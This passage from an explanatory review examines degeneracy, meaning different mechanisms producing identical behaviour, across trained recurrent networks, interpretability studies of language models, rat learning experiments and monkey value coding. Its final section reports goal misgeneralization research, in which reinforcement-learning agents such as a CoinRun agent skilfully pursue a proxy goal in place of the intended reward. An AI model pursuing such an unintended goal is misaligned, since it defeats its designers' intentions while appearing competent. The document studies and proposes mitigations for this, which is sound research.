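where E_x is the total activity cost and E_q is the total sensitivity to noise. For a delay of 10 time units the product is at least 100. A network at that limit can halve its activity cost only by doubling its sensitivity. In nonlinear networks the exact rule no longer holds, but the researchers found roughly the same trade-off.

They then compared networks with recordings from the premotor cortex of mice that had to remember a left or right cue. They trained the networks to reproduce one summary of the recorded activity, up to just after the signal to respond, and tested how well the networks predicted the activity that followed. Activity faded too quickly in networks under strong pressure to keep it low, and never faded in those under strong pressure to keep weights small. Networks between these extremes predicted best. As in the mice, small patterns of activity that account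 for little of the overall variation could reverse an intermediate network's choice.

This is better evidence than a fit to the training data, because the training did not include the response period. It shows that the combination of pressures is enough to produce the mouse-like pattern, though another combination might too. Qian and Pehlevan also note that the tasks involve remembering only one thing, and say they don't know how a brain would learn the connections that low activity favours.

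### Several ways to switch a rhythm

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) found that networks developed different mechanisms without a special penalty to make them differ. They trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms, ranging from 4–7 to 30–50 cycles per second, after a brief cue. The training criterion measured only how much of the power in the units' average activity fell within the right frequency band.

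The networks switched rhythms in three ways. A different group of units could become active. The average activity could shift, which changed the frequency at which the network tended to oscillate. Or the units could keep oscillating at the old frequency but out of step with one another, so that their contributions cancelled in the average.

When the networks switched from 8–13 to 14–29 cycles per second, 13 of the 20 relied on cancellation to remove the old oscillation from the output, and 7 suppressed it within the units. In one of the 13, the old oscillation was on average about twice as strong in individual units after the switch, yet it had almost vanished from the output. Someone who recorded single units in that network would think the old oscillation was still running.

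Other features were common to the networks. Fast rhythms depended on the units that respond fastest. When the researchers held the fastest 10 per cent of units at their average activity, the two fastest rhythms essentially disappeared in the typical network. When they did the same to the slowest 10 per cent, the fastest rhythm kept 96 per cent of its power. A conclusion about fast units drawn from a single network would therefore have applied to the others, unlike a conclusion about how the network removes the old rhythm, but researchers would need to compare all 20 networks to learn which conclusions generalize.

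### When one network can stand for others

The rarer a mechanism is, the more networks it takes to find it. If 65 per cent of runs give one mechanism and 35 per cent the other, as in the rhythm study, five runs will all give the same mechanism about 12 per cent of the time, and ten runs about 1 per cent of the time. These figures apply to one training method, and more runs of that method will not reveal a solution it never reaches.

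A single network reasonably represents others trained on the same task if the claim is about dynamics, the task is demanding, and a modest number of repeated runs agree. Its individual weights are a poor guide to those of the other networks. Apart from this variation between runs, several explanations may fit the same behaviour even within one network.

In a plain-language account of *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers who want a shared mechanism to use larger networks, regularization or harder tasks, and those who want to model individual differences to use smaller networks or lazier learning. Following the first part of this advice makes networks more similar to one another, but not necessarily to a brain. For example, a penalty on large weights favours persistent activity in memory tasks,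 but the mouse recordings matched networks that were under less pressure to keep their weights small.

A researcher who argues that a network works like a brain needs rival networks that also solve the task and a measurement on which they differ. A single network cannot represent all the animals if they differ from one another, as the rats choosing between sounds did. Huang and colleagues suggest adjusting training until a group of networks varies as much as a group of animals does. But networks that vary as much as the rats did could still differ from them in other ways, so they would also have to reproduce the link between each rat's neural activity and its choices.

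## Checking whether an explanation of one trained network is unique

Retraining produces many networks with the same function. Studying only one of them avoids that variation, but several explanations, or simpler descriptions of what its weights do, may still pass every test the researcher applies. More measurements might determine one crab's conductances, but they would not single out one explanation of the network, because the researcher already knows every weight.

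Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. They define an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs, and researchers can start by looking for either.

### Two strategies and their tests

Researchers who start by locating a behaviour in the network look for a subcircuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that produces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its units. They test the subcircuit by measuring its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's. A subcircuit that matches the network on 97 of 100 inputs has an error of 0.03.

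Researchers who start with an algorithm look for units whose activity represents the algorithm's intermediate values. They test the match by replacing the units' activity on one input with their activity on another. For example, a network might compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold.

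Suppose a researcher thinks a particular unit carries the statement "at least one input is 1". To test this, the researcher runs the network on the inputs (1, 0), where the statement is true, and saves the unit's activity. The researcher then runs the network on (0, 0) and replaces the unit's activity with the saved value. Making the same swap in the algorithm turns the statement true, and since the inputs are still not both 1, the output changes from 0 to 1. The network passes on this pair of inputs if its output also becomes 1. The score is

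accuracy = pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs

Four possible inputs give 16 input pairs for each intermediate value, and a perfect score is 1. This test is stricter than subcircuit error, which compares only outputs.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They ran every possible subcircuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR without error. They then searched each of these for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit so that the gates matched the units' activity, and found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per subcircuit, or 45,543 in total. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

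One unit can have two interpretations. If a unit adds two binary inputs, its activity is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who treats anything above 0.5 as "true" will call the unit an OR gate, and one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an AND gate.

The totals overstate how many of the explanations differ. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single subcircuit. Let P and Q be the values of its two units in the last hidden layer. One interpretation gives the output as "not P", and another as "Q and not P". These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. A researcher can produce that combination by taking P from the run on (0, 1) and inserting it into the run on (1, 1). The two interpretations then predict different outputs, so at most one can match the network's.

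Some of the algorithms are also the same calculation with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. For example, "at least one, and not both" becomes "not (both or neither)", and the two map onto the same units in that network. Even after such duplicates are removed, the location is not unique, because either of two units can carry "at least one input is 1" with perfect swap accuracy.

### Larger networks and more tasks

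When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. The counts of interpretations are minimums, because the search covered only subcircuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

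Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. With three units per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the researchers increased the number of logic gates learned at once to four, and did not change significantly beyond that. This resembles the earlier finding that a neuron with more properties to regulate has fewer working sets of channels, but here the extra requirements reduce the number of explanations of each network.

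Training on noisy inputs did not make the explanations unique. It cut the average number of perfect subcircuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations of each from 2,270 to 16,400. The researchers also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

To try more realistic data, they trained a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units. They could not feasibly list every subcircuit of the whole network, so they searched only the narrow end and found 3,209 subcircuits that reproduced its output. Any of these, joined to the unchanged front part, forms a subcircuit of the whole network. The part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks, so the experiment is better evidence about realistic data than about realistic size.

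### Do the results carry over to language models?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from large language models, and that the problem might not arise in those models. Later work has also found several subcircuits for the same task in language models, though only in small ones.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard test. Given "After Ana and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to", the model should prefer "Ana" to "Tom". The researchers found one subcircuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections, much as Qian and Pehlevan penalized networks that resembled earlier ones. Both subcircuits got every example right. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

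But when the researchers removed either subcircuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, close to guessing, although all but 96 of the other's connections remained. If the other subcircuit could do the task unaided inside the model, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the connections the two subcircuits share matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes.

Repeated searches also found shared connections. Of 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of 20 subcircuits, only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 alone gave over 90 per cent accuracy, and three connections gave 86.7 per cent, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, while removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 per cent. When the researchers barred all three, they could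 not find a good subcircuit for the whole task, but they could after splitting the task by the order of the names. The subcircuit is therefore not unique, but the alternatives share important connections.

Different subcircuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 subcircuits from five language models that had to continue a repeated sequence of words, using common words for some extractions and rarer words for others. Subcircuits from words of similar frequency shared 39 to 80 per cent of their connections, depending on the model, and those from words of different frequency shared only one to three percentage points less. Connections that the search selected for only one frequency range were not specialized for it, since they improved performance on words in other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as on words in their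 own.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow two rules that depended on different components, and the method found that the subcircuits differed in both structure and function. Without this check, the similarity between subcircuits would be weaker evidence, just as a matching response to a perturbation is weak evidence if different animal circuits would respond the same way.

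### Later layers that compensate for removed ones

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Researchers often measure a layer's importance by replacing its output with one from an unrelated prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. For most layers and prompts, replacing a layer's output reduced the score of the model's preferred answer by less than the layer had directly contributed. In one example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they removed attention layer 18's contribution.

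Removing a layer can lower an answer's score by less than the layer contributed, even when no backup has taken over. McGrath and colleagues also found late layers that lower the preferred answer's score, and lower it less after an earlier layer is removed. If one layer adds 10 points to an answer's score and a later layer responds by subtracting 3, removing the first lowers the score by only 7 points.

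Corrections of this kind are common in undisturbed models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output. The average similarity between the two outputs was about −0.2 on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical in direction), so for outputs of equal size, the later one would undo about a fifth of the earlier one. The correction also grew or shrank with the earlier layer's output. This correction is unlikely to explain the whole Hydra effect, since layer 20 comes two layers after layer 18 and increased its support for the answer.

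Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative subcircuits differ from backups because they are already active when the model runs normally. Their accuracy test doesn't establish this, because it runs each subcircuit with everything else switched off. This disturbs the model far more than removing one layer does, and a subcircuit could do more of the task under those conditions than it normally does.

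*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that a subcircuit is also ambiguous when a network has two routes that are each sufficient for the behaviour. A subcircuit containing only route A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one containing only route B. In this case, adding tests that intervene on one component at a time makes the explanation unique again. Price and Friston's argument about damage to two brain regions has the same structure.

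### Testing every subset of 12 units

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of units and showing that the model's answer changes. For example, the company Goodfire reported that removing 18 units from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many units such a group needs. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

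Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the correct answer is Scar and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activity with their activity on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activity of 12 random units never had this effect.

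The whole group was rarely needed to change the answer, and the smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight units. In 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the scores of the two answers, without checking the text the model would produce.

Whether such pairs exist depends partly on the model's confidence. Suppose each of the 12 units lowers the correct answer's lead by 1 point. If the lead is 3.5, any four units reverse it, so the group contains three separate subsets that work. If the lead is 6.5, reversing it takes seven units, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The units' real effects were also roughly additive. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead.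 Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the contrast may be exaggerated. In the cases where no separate subsets appeared, units outside the 12 might also have worked.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of units can pass the usual checks and still mislead. The model chose between two options for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected units to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. The selected units' effects added up almost perfectly, and the group also worked on rephrased and new questions. A researcher could easily conclude that these units hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

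But when Yavuz replaced the units' activity with their activity on questions about other capitals, the lead hardly changed. The units were almost equally active whatever the question, so setting them to zero had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on. Random units are a poor control for this, because most of them don't affect the answer to any question.

The study is a preprint by one author. It used at most 11 two-step questions per model, with one random group per question, and changed activity only at the last position in the prompt. The percentages could easily change in a larger study, but a single clear case in the capitals experiment is enough to show that the usual controls can miss something.

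### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Uniqueness arguably doesn't matter if an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues treat this position as reasonable, and for some purposes it is. Someone who wants to change the answer to the *Lion King* question can use any subset that works, and Yavuz found that the subsets' effects carried over to rephrasings of the question.

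The defence fails when people use the explanation for something they haven't tested. Setting the 12 units in the capitals experiment to zero reliably weakens correct answers to new questions, so the units allow prediction and control. But changing those units probably wouldn't make the model forget just one capital. An explanation needs to predict the results of the interventions people plan to make. Explanations that agree on ordinary inputs may disagree about those results, like the two XOR interpretations that differ only after a swap.

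Non-uniqueness is also a problem when people want the explanation itself. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) considers companies that might use subcircuits to document how their systems work, as European law requires for some of them. Using GPT-2 and the same name task as Chen and colleagues, Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to remove a connection and how to score the result. A fixed rule turned each of the 7,561 usable results into a statement about which layers matter and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the next most common to late layers.

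This figure overstates the disagreement between good explanations. A third of the subcircuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Among subcircuits of equal size, the statements differed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for random subcircuits. Mahale also argues that the subcircuits are not interchangeable, because knowing which examples one gets right barely helps predict which ones another gets right. But two subcircuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time would agree on about nine examples in ten even if their errors were unrelated. The study covers one model and one task, but a disagreement rate of 27 per cent would still be a serious problem for an official document.

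### Would stricter criteria leave one explanation?

A simple criterion is to prefer the smallest subcircuit. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. A small subcircuit can also be less accurate. Chen and colleagues' three-connection subcircuit, for example, got 13 per cent of the examples wrong.

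Stricter tests remove some candidate subcircuits. Researchers often test a subcircuit by keeping all of a unit's outputs, even if the subcircuit includes only some of them. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Their own subcircuits passed the stricter test but still differed from one another. Mahale found that requiring every analyst to use the same score, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced disagreement only from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent.

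Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing on causal abstraction, a theory that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, an algorithm either is a causal abstraction of a network or isn't, so the theory cannot rank partial explanations. Explanations of language models are usually partial. If no candidate meets the requirements exactly, researchers have to allow some error, and several candidates may then pass again.

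Researchers can also state the assumptions behind a claim of uniqueness. *Position* (2026) lists some for experiments that replace internal activity, including that the chosen components cover every causal pathway and that the replacement doesn't activate a dormant one. Compensation between layers is a reason to doubt both assumptions. Researchers can test them by removing components together and measuring whether other layers change their contributions.

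Researchers can also report what the working subcircuits share. In the repeated-sequence task, Makou and colleagues found that connections selected for most kinds of words recovered at least 99 per cent of the subcircuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Connections selected for every kind recovered only 14 to 71 per cent, so the shared core depends on how strictly a researcher defines "shared".

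## Testing which goal a behaviour serves

People often explain a behaviour by its goal, saying that a rat presses a lever to get food or that a game-playing network runs right to reach the coin at the end of the level. These explanations have the same problem as explanations based on conductances or subcircuits, because a system with a different goal, or none, might behave in exactly the same way.

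A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it expects the food and wants it. Psychologists call this a goal-directed action. Alternatively, the sight of the lever may trigger the press automatically, whether or not the rat expects food, because food followed earlier presses and strengthened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Psychologists call this a habit.

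### Making the food undesirable

Suppose a goal-directed press has strength p × v, where p is how likely the rat thinks a press is to bring the food and v is how much it wants that food now. A habit has strength h, which rises a little with each reward in training. If p is 0.5, v is 10 and h is 5, both strengths are 5, so a goal-directed rat and a habitual rat press equally often. If the food then becomes disgusting, v and the strength of the goal-directed press drop to 0, but the habit stays at 5 because only further experience with the lever can change it.

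Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used this difference to test hungry rats. The rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

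The lever delivered no food during the test, an arrangement called extinction. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) explain in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* that if a press had produced the disgusting food, the bad experience could have weakened a habit too. Because both groups had acquired an aversion, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference between them. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced, and that knowledge affected their pressing.

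The result doesn't show that all of the rats' pressing was goal-directed. Goals and habit may both control a rat's pressing at once, and any pressing that survives devaluation could be habit. The balance also changes with practice, because the amount of training is critical to whether an action becomes a habit. Two rats that press at the same rate may therefore press for different reasons, and one rat's reasons may change over time.

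### Two routes to the same food

Rats can also reach food in a maze in more than one way. In the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns in a maze. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, traces the dispute to Edward Tolman, who thought rats learn where things are and act on expectations, and Clark Hull, who thought they learn to make particular movements in response to particular stimuli. If the rat always starts from the same place and the food is always in the same arm, both kinds of learning work, because the rat can either go to the food's location or make the turn that has always led there.

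An experimenter can test whether a rat in a maze has learned a place or a turn by starting it from the opposite arm. A rat that learned the place turns the other way to reach it, while a rat that learned the turn makes the same turn and ends up in the wrong arm.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *INACTIVATION OF HIPPOCAMPUS OR CAUDATE-NUCLEUS WITH LIDOCAINE*, combined this probe with a temporary loss of brain function. They trained rats in a cross-shaped maze, with four trials a day for 14 days, always from the same start box and with food in the same arm. On Days 8 and 16, each rat had a single probe trial from the opposite box. Three minutes beforehand, the experimenters injected either saline, which has no effect, or the anaesthetic lidocaine, which silences neurons. They injected it on both sides of the brain, into either the hippocampus or the dorsolateral part of the caudate nucleus.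 The table gives the choice that predominated in each group:

| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

With more training, the untreated rats switched from going to the place to repeating the turn. But when the caudate was silenced on Day 16, rats still went to the place, so they had not forgotten where the food was. By Day 16, rats had two ways of reaching the food and could use either one when the other was blocked.

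On Day 8, silencing the hippocampus left no preference, which suggests that the turning habit had not yet formed. Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, instead describe the same treatment as causing rats to use the turn early on. If that were right, the habit would already have been present on Day 8 but hidden. One component of their model learns the layout of the maze and another learns which turns are rewarded, and the model gives more weight to whichever has recently made better predictions. It reproduces the shift from place to turn and is a plausible account of how two systems share control, but a fit to group choices is weak evidence for that particular weighting rule.

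Lidocaine acts within minutes, so the rats' brains had little time to compensate, unlike those of the worms with chronically silenced neurons. The main weakness is that each probe gave only one choice between two arms, so a group with no overall preference could contain rats that are each committed to one strategy, or rats that are all guessing.

Later results show how much the shift depends on conditions. *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum* (2018) reports an experiment in which 12 rats were evenly divided between place and turn strategies on both Day 8 and Day 16. Eight of the rats had switched between the two tests, and because the overall split did not change, four must have switched in each direction. Goodman concludes that either strategy can dominate, depending on the amount of training, the visual surroundings and the animal's emotional arousal. The link between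 strategies and brain regions varies too. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* (2012) cites a water-maze experiment in which damage to either of two parts of the dorsal striatum, which includes the caudate, did not change the proportions of place and turn learners.

A rat that goes to the right place may still do so out of habit, so the probe from the opposite arm can't show whether the rat wants the food. Kosaki and colleagues therefore added devaluation to the probe. They tested 24 trained rats in a T-shaped maze with no food in it, once after the rats had eaten their fill of the chocolate pellets they had been earning and once after they had eaten their fill of their ordinary food. Both times the rats started from the opposite arm. After ordinary food, 14 rats went to the place and 10 repeated the turn. After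 chocolate, six went to the place and 18 repeated the turn. The researchers conclude that going to the place depends on wanting the food and that the turn is a habit.

Another possible explanation is that a rat remembers where the chocolate was, has had enough of it, and chooses the other arm to avoid it. The experimenters would score this as a repeated turn. Kosaki and colleagues reply that a rat with little reason to run should take longer to choose, and the rats took no longer after devaluation. Their second experiment is better evidence against this explanation. In a room with clearer landmarks, healthy rats mostly went to where the food had been even after eating the pellets, but they took longer to get there. Unwanted food therefore slowed them without sending them to the other arm. Rats with hippocampal damage mostly repeated the turn whether or not they had eaten the pellets.

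### Do neurons encode what an option is worth?

Many neuroscientists think that an animal choosing between two foods computes the value of each and then compares them. They have looked for these values in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reviews the evidence, much of which comes from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, who reported in 2006 that neurons in this region encode value on a common scale.

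In one task, a monkey chooses between two juices offered in varying amounts. If it is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, then two drops of A are worth the same to it as six drops of B. A neuron that encodes the value of the chosen juice should fire equally when the monkey chooses either, although the taste and amount differ. Experimenters found such neurons, as well as neurons that encode the value of one offer and neurons that encode which juice the monkey chose. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the comparison without altering the offer values.

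Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not by default compute economic values, meaning single numbers that apply to any good and do not depend on the alternatives. They cite Milton Friedman's comparison of economic agents to a skilled billiards player, who plays as if he knew geometry but need not know any. An animal may likewise choose as if it compared values without computing them.

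They also argue that the recordings have other explanations. Value varies with attention, the vigour of movement and the identity of the object on offer. If a neuron fires at a different, arbitrary rate for each of three juices, two of the six possible orders match the order of value, either rising or falling, so a third of such neurons would seem to track value. Some neurons also respond weakly to an option when the alternative is better and strongly when the alternative is worse, which looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one.

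Advocates of value signals can partly answer the last point. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that the firing rate of a neuron encoding an offer's value varies linearly with that value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range of values available. If the range doubles, the same offer adds half as many spikes. If the rest of the brain used these rates without correction, changing the range should bias the monkey's choices, but it doesn't. Some later stage must correct for the range, so a response that depends on context can still carry information about value. This answer doesn't exclude a code for identity or attention.

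As an alternative, Hayden and Niv propose that animals learn directly which action to take. In a standard model, one component, the critic, learns how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole, and another, the actor, learns how strongly to favour each action. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's preferences may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always gets the most juice available, but its preferences don't encode that two drops are better than one or that the last two actions are equally good.

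They suggest a test based on addition. If neurons encode value, their response to a new combination of two offers of 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. If the neurons instead encode the identity of familiar offers, there is no reason to expect this. When they wrote, they knew of no one who had run this experiment.

### What degeneracy adds to the dispute

Like the two ways of counting clicks described earlier, two ways of comparing options can agree on every trial. Suppose that each option has a sweetness S and a probability of delivery P, and that the animal gives them weights a and b. It can add up each option's value and compare the totals, or compare sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability and then add the differences. The results are the same, because

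(a × S₁ + b × P₁) − (a × S₂ + b × P₂) = a × (S₁ − S₂) + b × (P₁ − P₂)

If the animal instead multiplied sweetness by probability, the two procedures would no longer be equivalent.

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, studied a task of this kind in two monkeys. Adding the attributes fitted the monkeys' choices better than multiplying them, so perfect choices could not have revealed whether the monkeys compared the options one attribute at a time or first combined each option's attributes. The experimenters therefore looked at mistakes. They displayed each attribute as a bar, whose colour determined whether taller meant better or worse. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars followed different rules and the two probability bars did too. Mixing the rules within an option did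 not increase mistakes. This suggests that the monkeys compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

The researchers also recorded 322 orbitofrontal neurons. At any moment, about 10 per cent encoded both attributes of the chosen option, as a neuron that encodes total value should, while 20 to 30 per cent encoded a single attribute. When a monkey looked at a bar, neurons encoded the attribute the bar showed relative to the same attribute of the other option.

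The result counts against value comparison in this task, but separate bars may have encouraged the monkeys to compare one attribute at a time. In another experiment, monkeys chose between juices that required different amounts of effort. According to *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* (2021), orbitofrontal neurons encoded offer values that combined all the attributes relevant to the choice, but neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of the same animals did not. A monkey might compute total values in one task and compare attributes in another, just as a rat can know both a place and a turn. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, so the dispute is partly about how often it does so and in which tasks. No single experiment can settle that.

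Degeneracy may also explain some of the conflicting effects of silencing brain regions. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the lateral orbital area made choices between juices erratic. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no effect on choice when they inactivated a neighbouring area. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose value they have directly experienced. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists three other regions that represent value and affect choices when experimenters manipulate them.

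Price and Friston argued about brain damage that losing one region may have little effect if another is enough. Animals may also differ in which region they rely on, as the rats choosing between sounds differed in how they selected the relevant feature. But these experiments also differ in area, species and task, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement, so a conflicting result is not necessarily evidence of degeneracy.

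### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

For a trained network, researchers at least know the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, after each move, and training favours a policy (a rule for choosing moves) that earns a high total. A reward t moves in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. But many different rewards have the same best policy, so a researcher cannot infer a single reward from the policy.

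Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general version of this in 1999. Give every state s any number you like, Φ(s), called its potential. For each move from s to s′, add

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The best policy doesn't change.

Take three states, A, B and C, with γ = 0.9. The agent starts at A and stops at C. It can go straight to C for a reward of 5, or go to B for nothing and then to C for 10. Going through B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so that is the best route. Now let the potentials of A, B and C be 4, −10 and 0:

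| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 4 = −13 | −13 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 | 20 |
| A to C | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 |

The route through B is now worth −13 + 0.9 × 20 = 5, and the direct route is worth 1. Both have lost 4, the potential of A, so the agent still goes through B. This always happens, because the potential of each state along the way is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every route.

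The new rewards might suggest that the agent hates going to B, while the original rewards suggest that it doesn't care. A perfect agent's choices wouldn't show which is right, even if a passage were closed or a new one added, because the potentials cancel on any route. This holds only if the agent discounts at the same rate as the added term. With a discount of 0.6, an agent would go through B under the original rewards (6 against 5) and straight to C under the new ones (−1 against 1).

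Other ambiguities are easier to resolve. Suppose a reward gives 1 for entering B and 0 otherwise. An agent with this reward also goes from A to B. If someone closes the passage from B to C, this agent still goes to B, whereas an agent with the original reward goes straight to C.

### Agents that learned another goal

Experiments with trained agents have produced this more serious kind of ambiguity. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small networks that played arcade-like games. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

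They call this goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward. To distinguish it from mere incompetence, they ask whether the agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward R, or if it is following a rule that pursues nothing. If pursuit explains the path better, they infer the reward with a form of Bayes' rule,

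p(R | path) ∝ p(path | R) × p(R)

When the coin is always at the end, any given path is equally probable under "reach the coin" and "reach the end". The formula then leaves the researcher's initial probabilities for the two goals unchanged, even after a million levels, but a single level with the coin elsewhere can change them a great deal.

When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin. In other cases it isn't obvious what the agent should have learned. The researchers trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training hadn't determined whether colour or shape mattered, and it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

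Even "reach the end" was ambiguous, because the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. Further experiments favoured moving right. The agent also had an actor and a critic, like the model that Hayden and Niv describe, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic associated high reward with a location, while the actor moved in a direction, so a researcher who inspected only the critic would have misjudged what the agent would do.

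*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ways of training agents that might prevent this. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and lies at the end in 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always runs to the end misses the other coin and earns 9.9 on average, against 10 for one that seeks coins. Training to maximize average reward could easily stop before correcting such a small difference. Regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward obtained. The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 10 on the one level where the coin is elsewhere, while the coin-seeker has none. Training to minimize the largest regret therefore puts strong pressure on the agent to correct the error.

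The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In experiments on small grid-like mazes, standard training produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. The guarantee can't extend to situations that training never includes. If the coin is at the end of every training level, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end both have zero regret on all of them.

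### Where is the goal?

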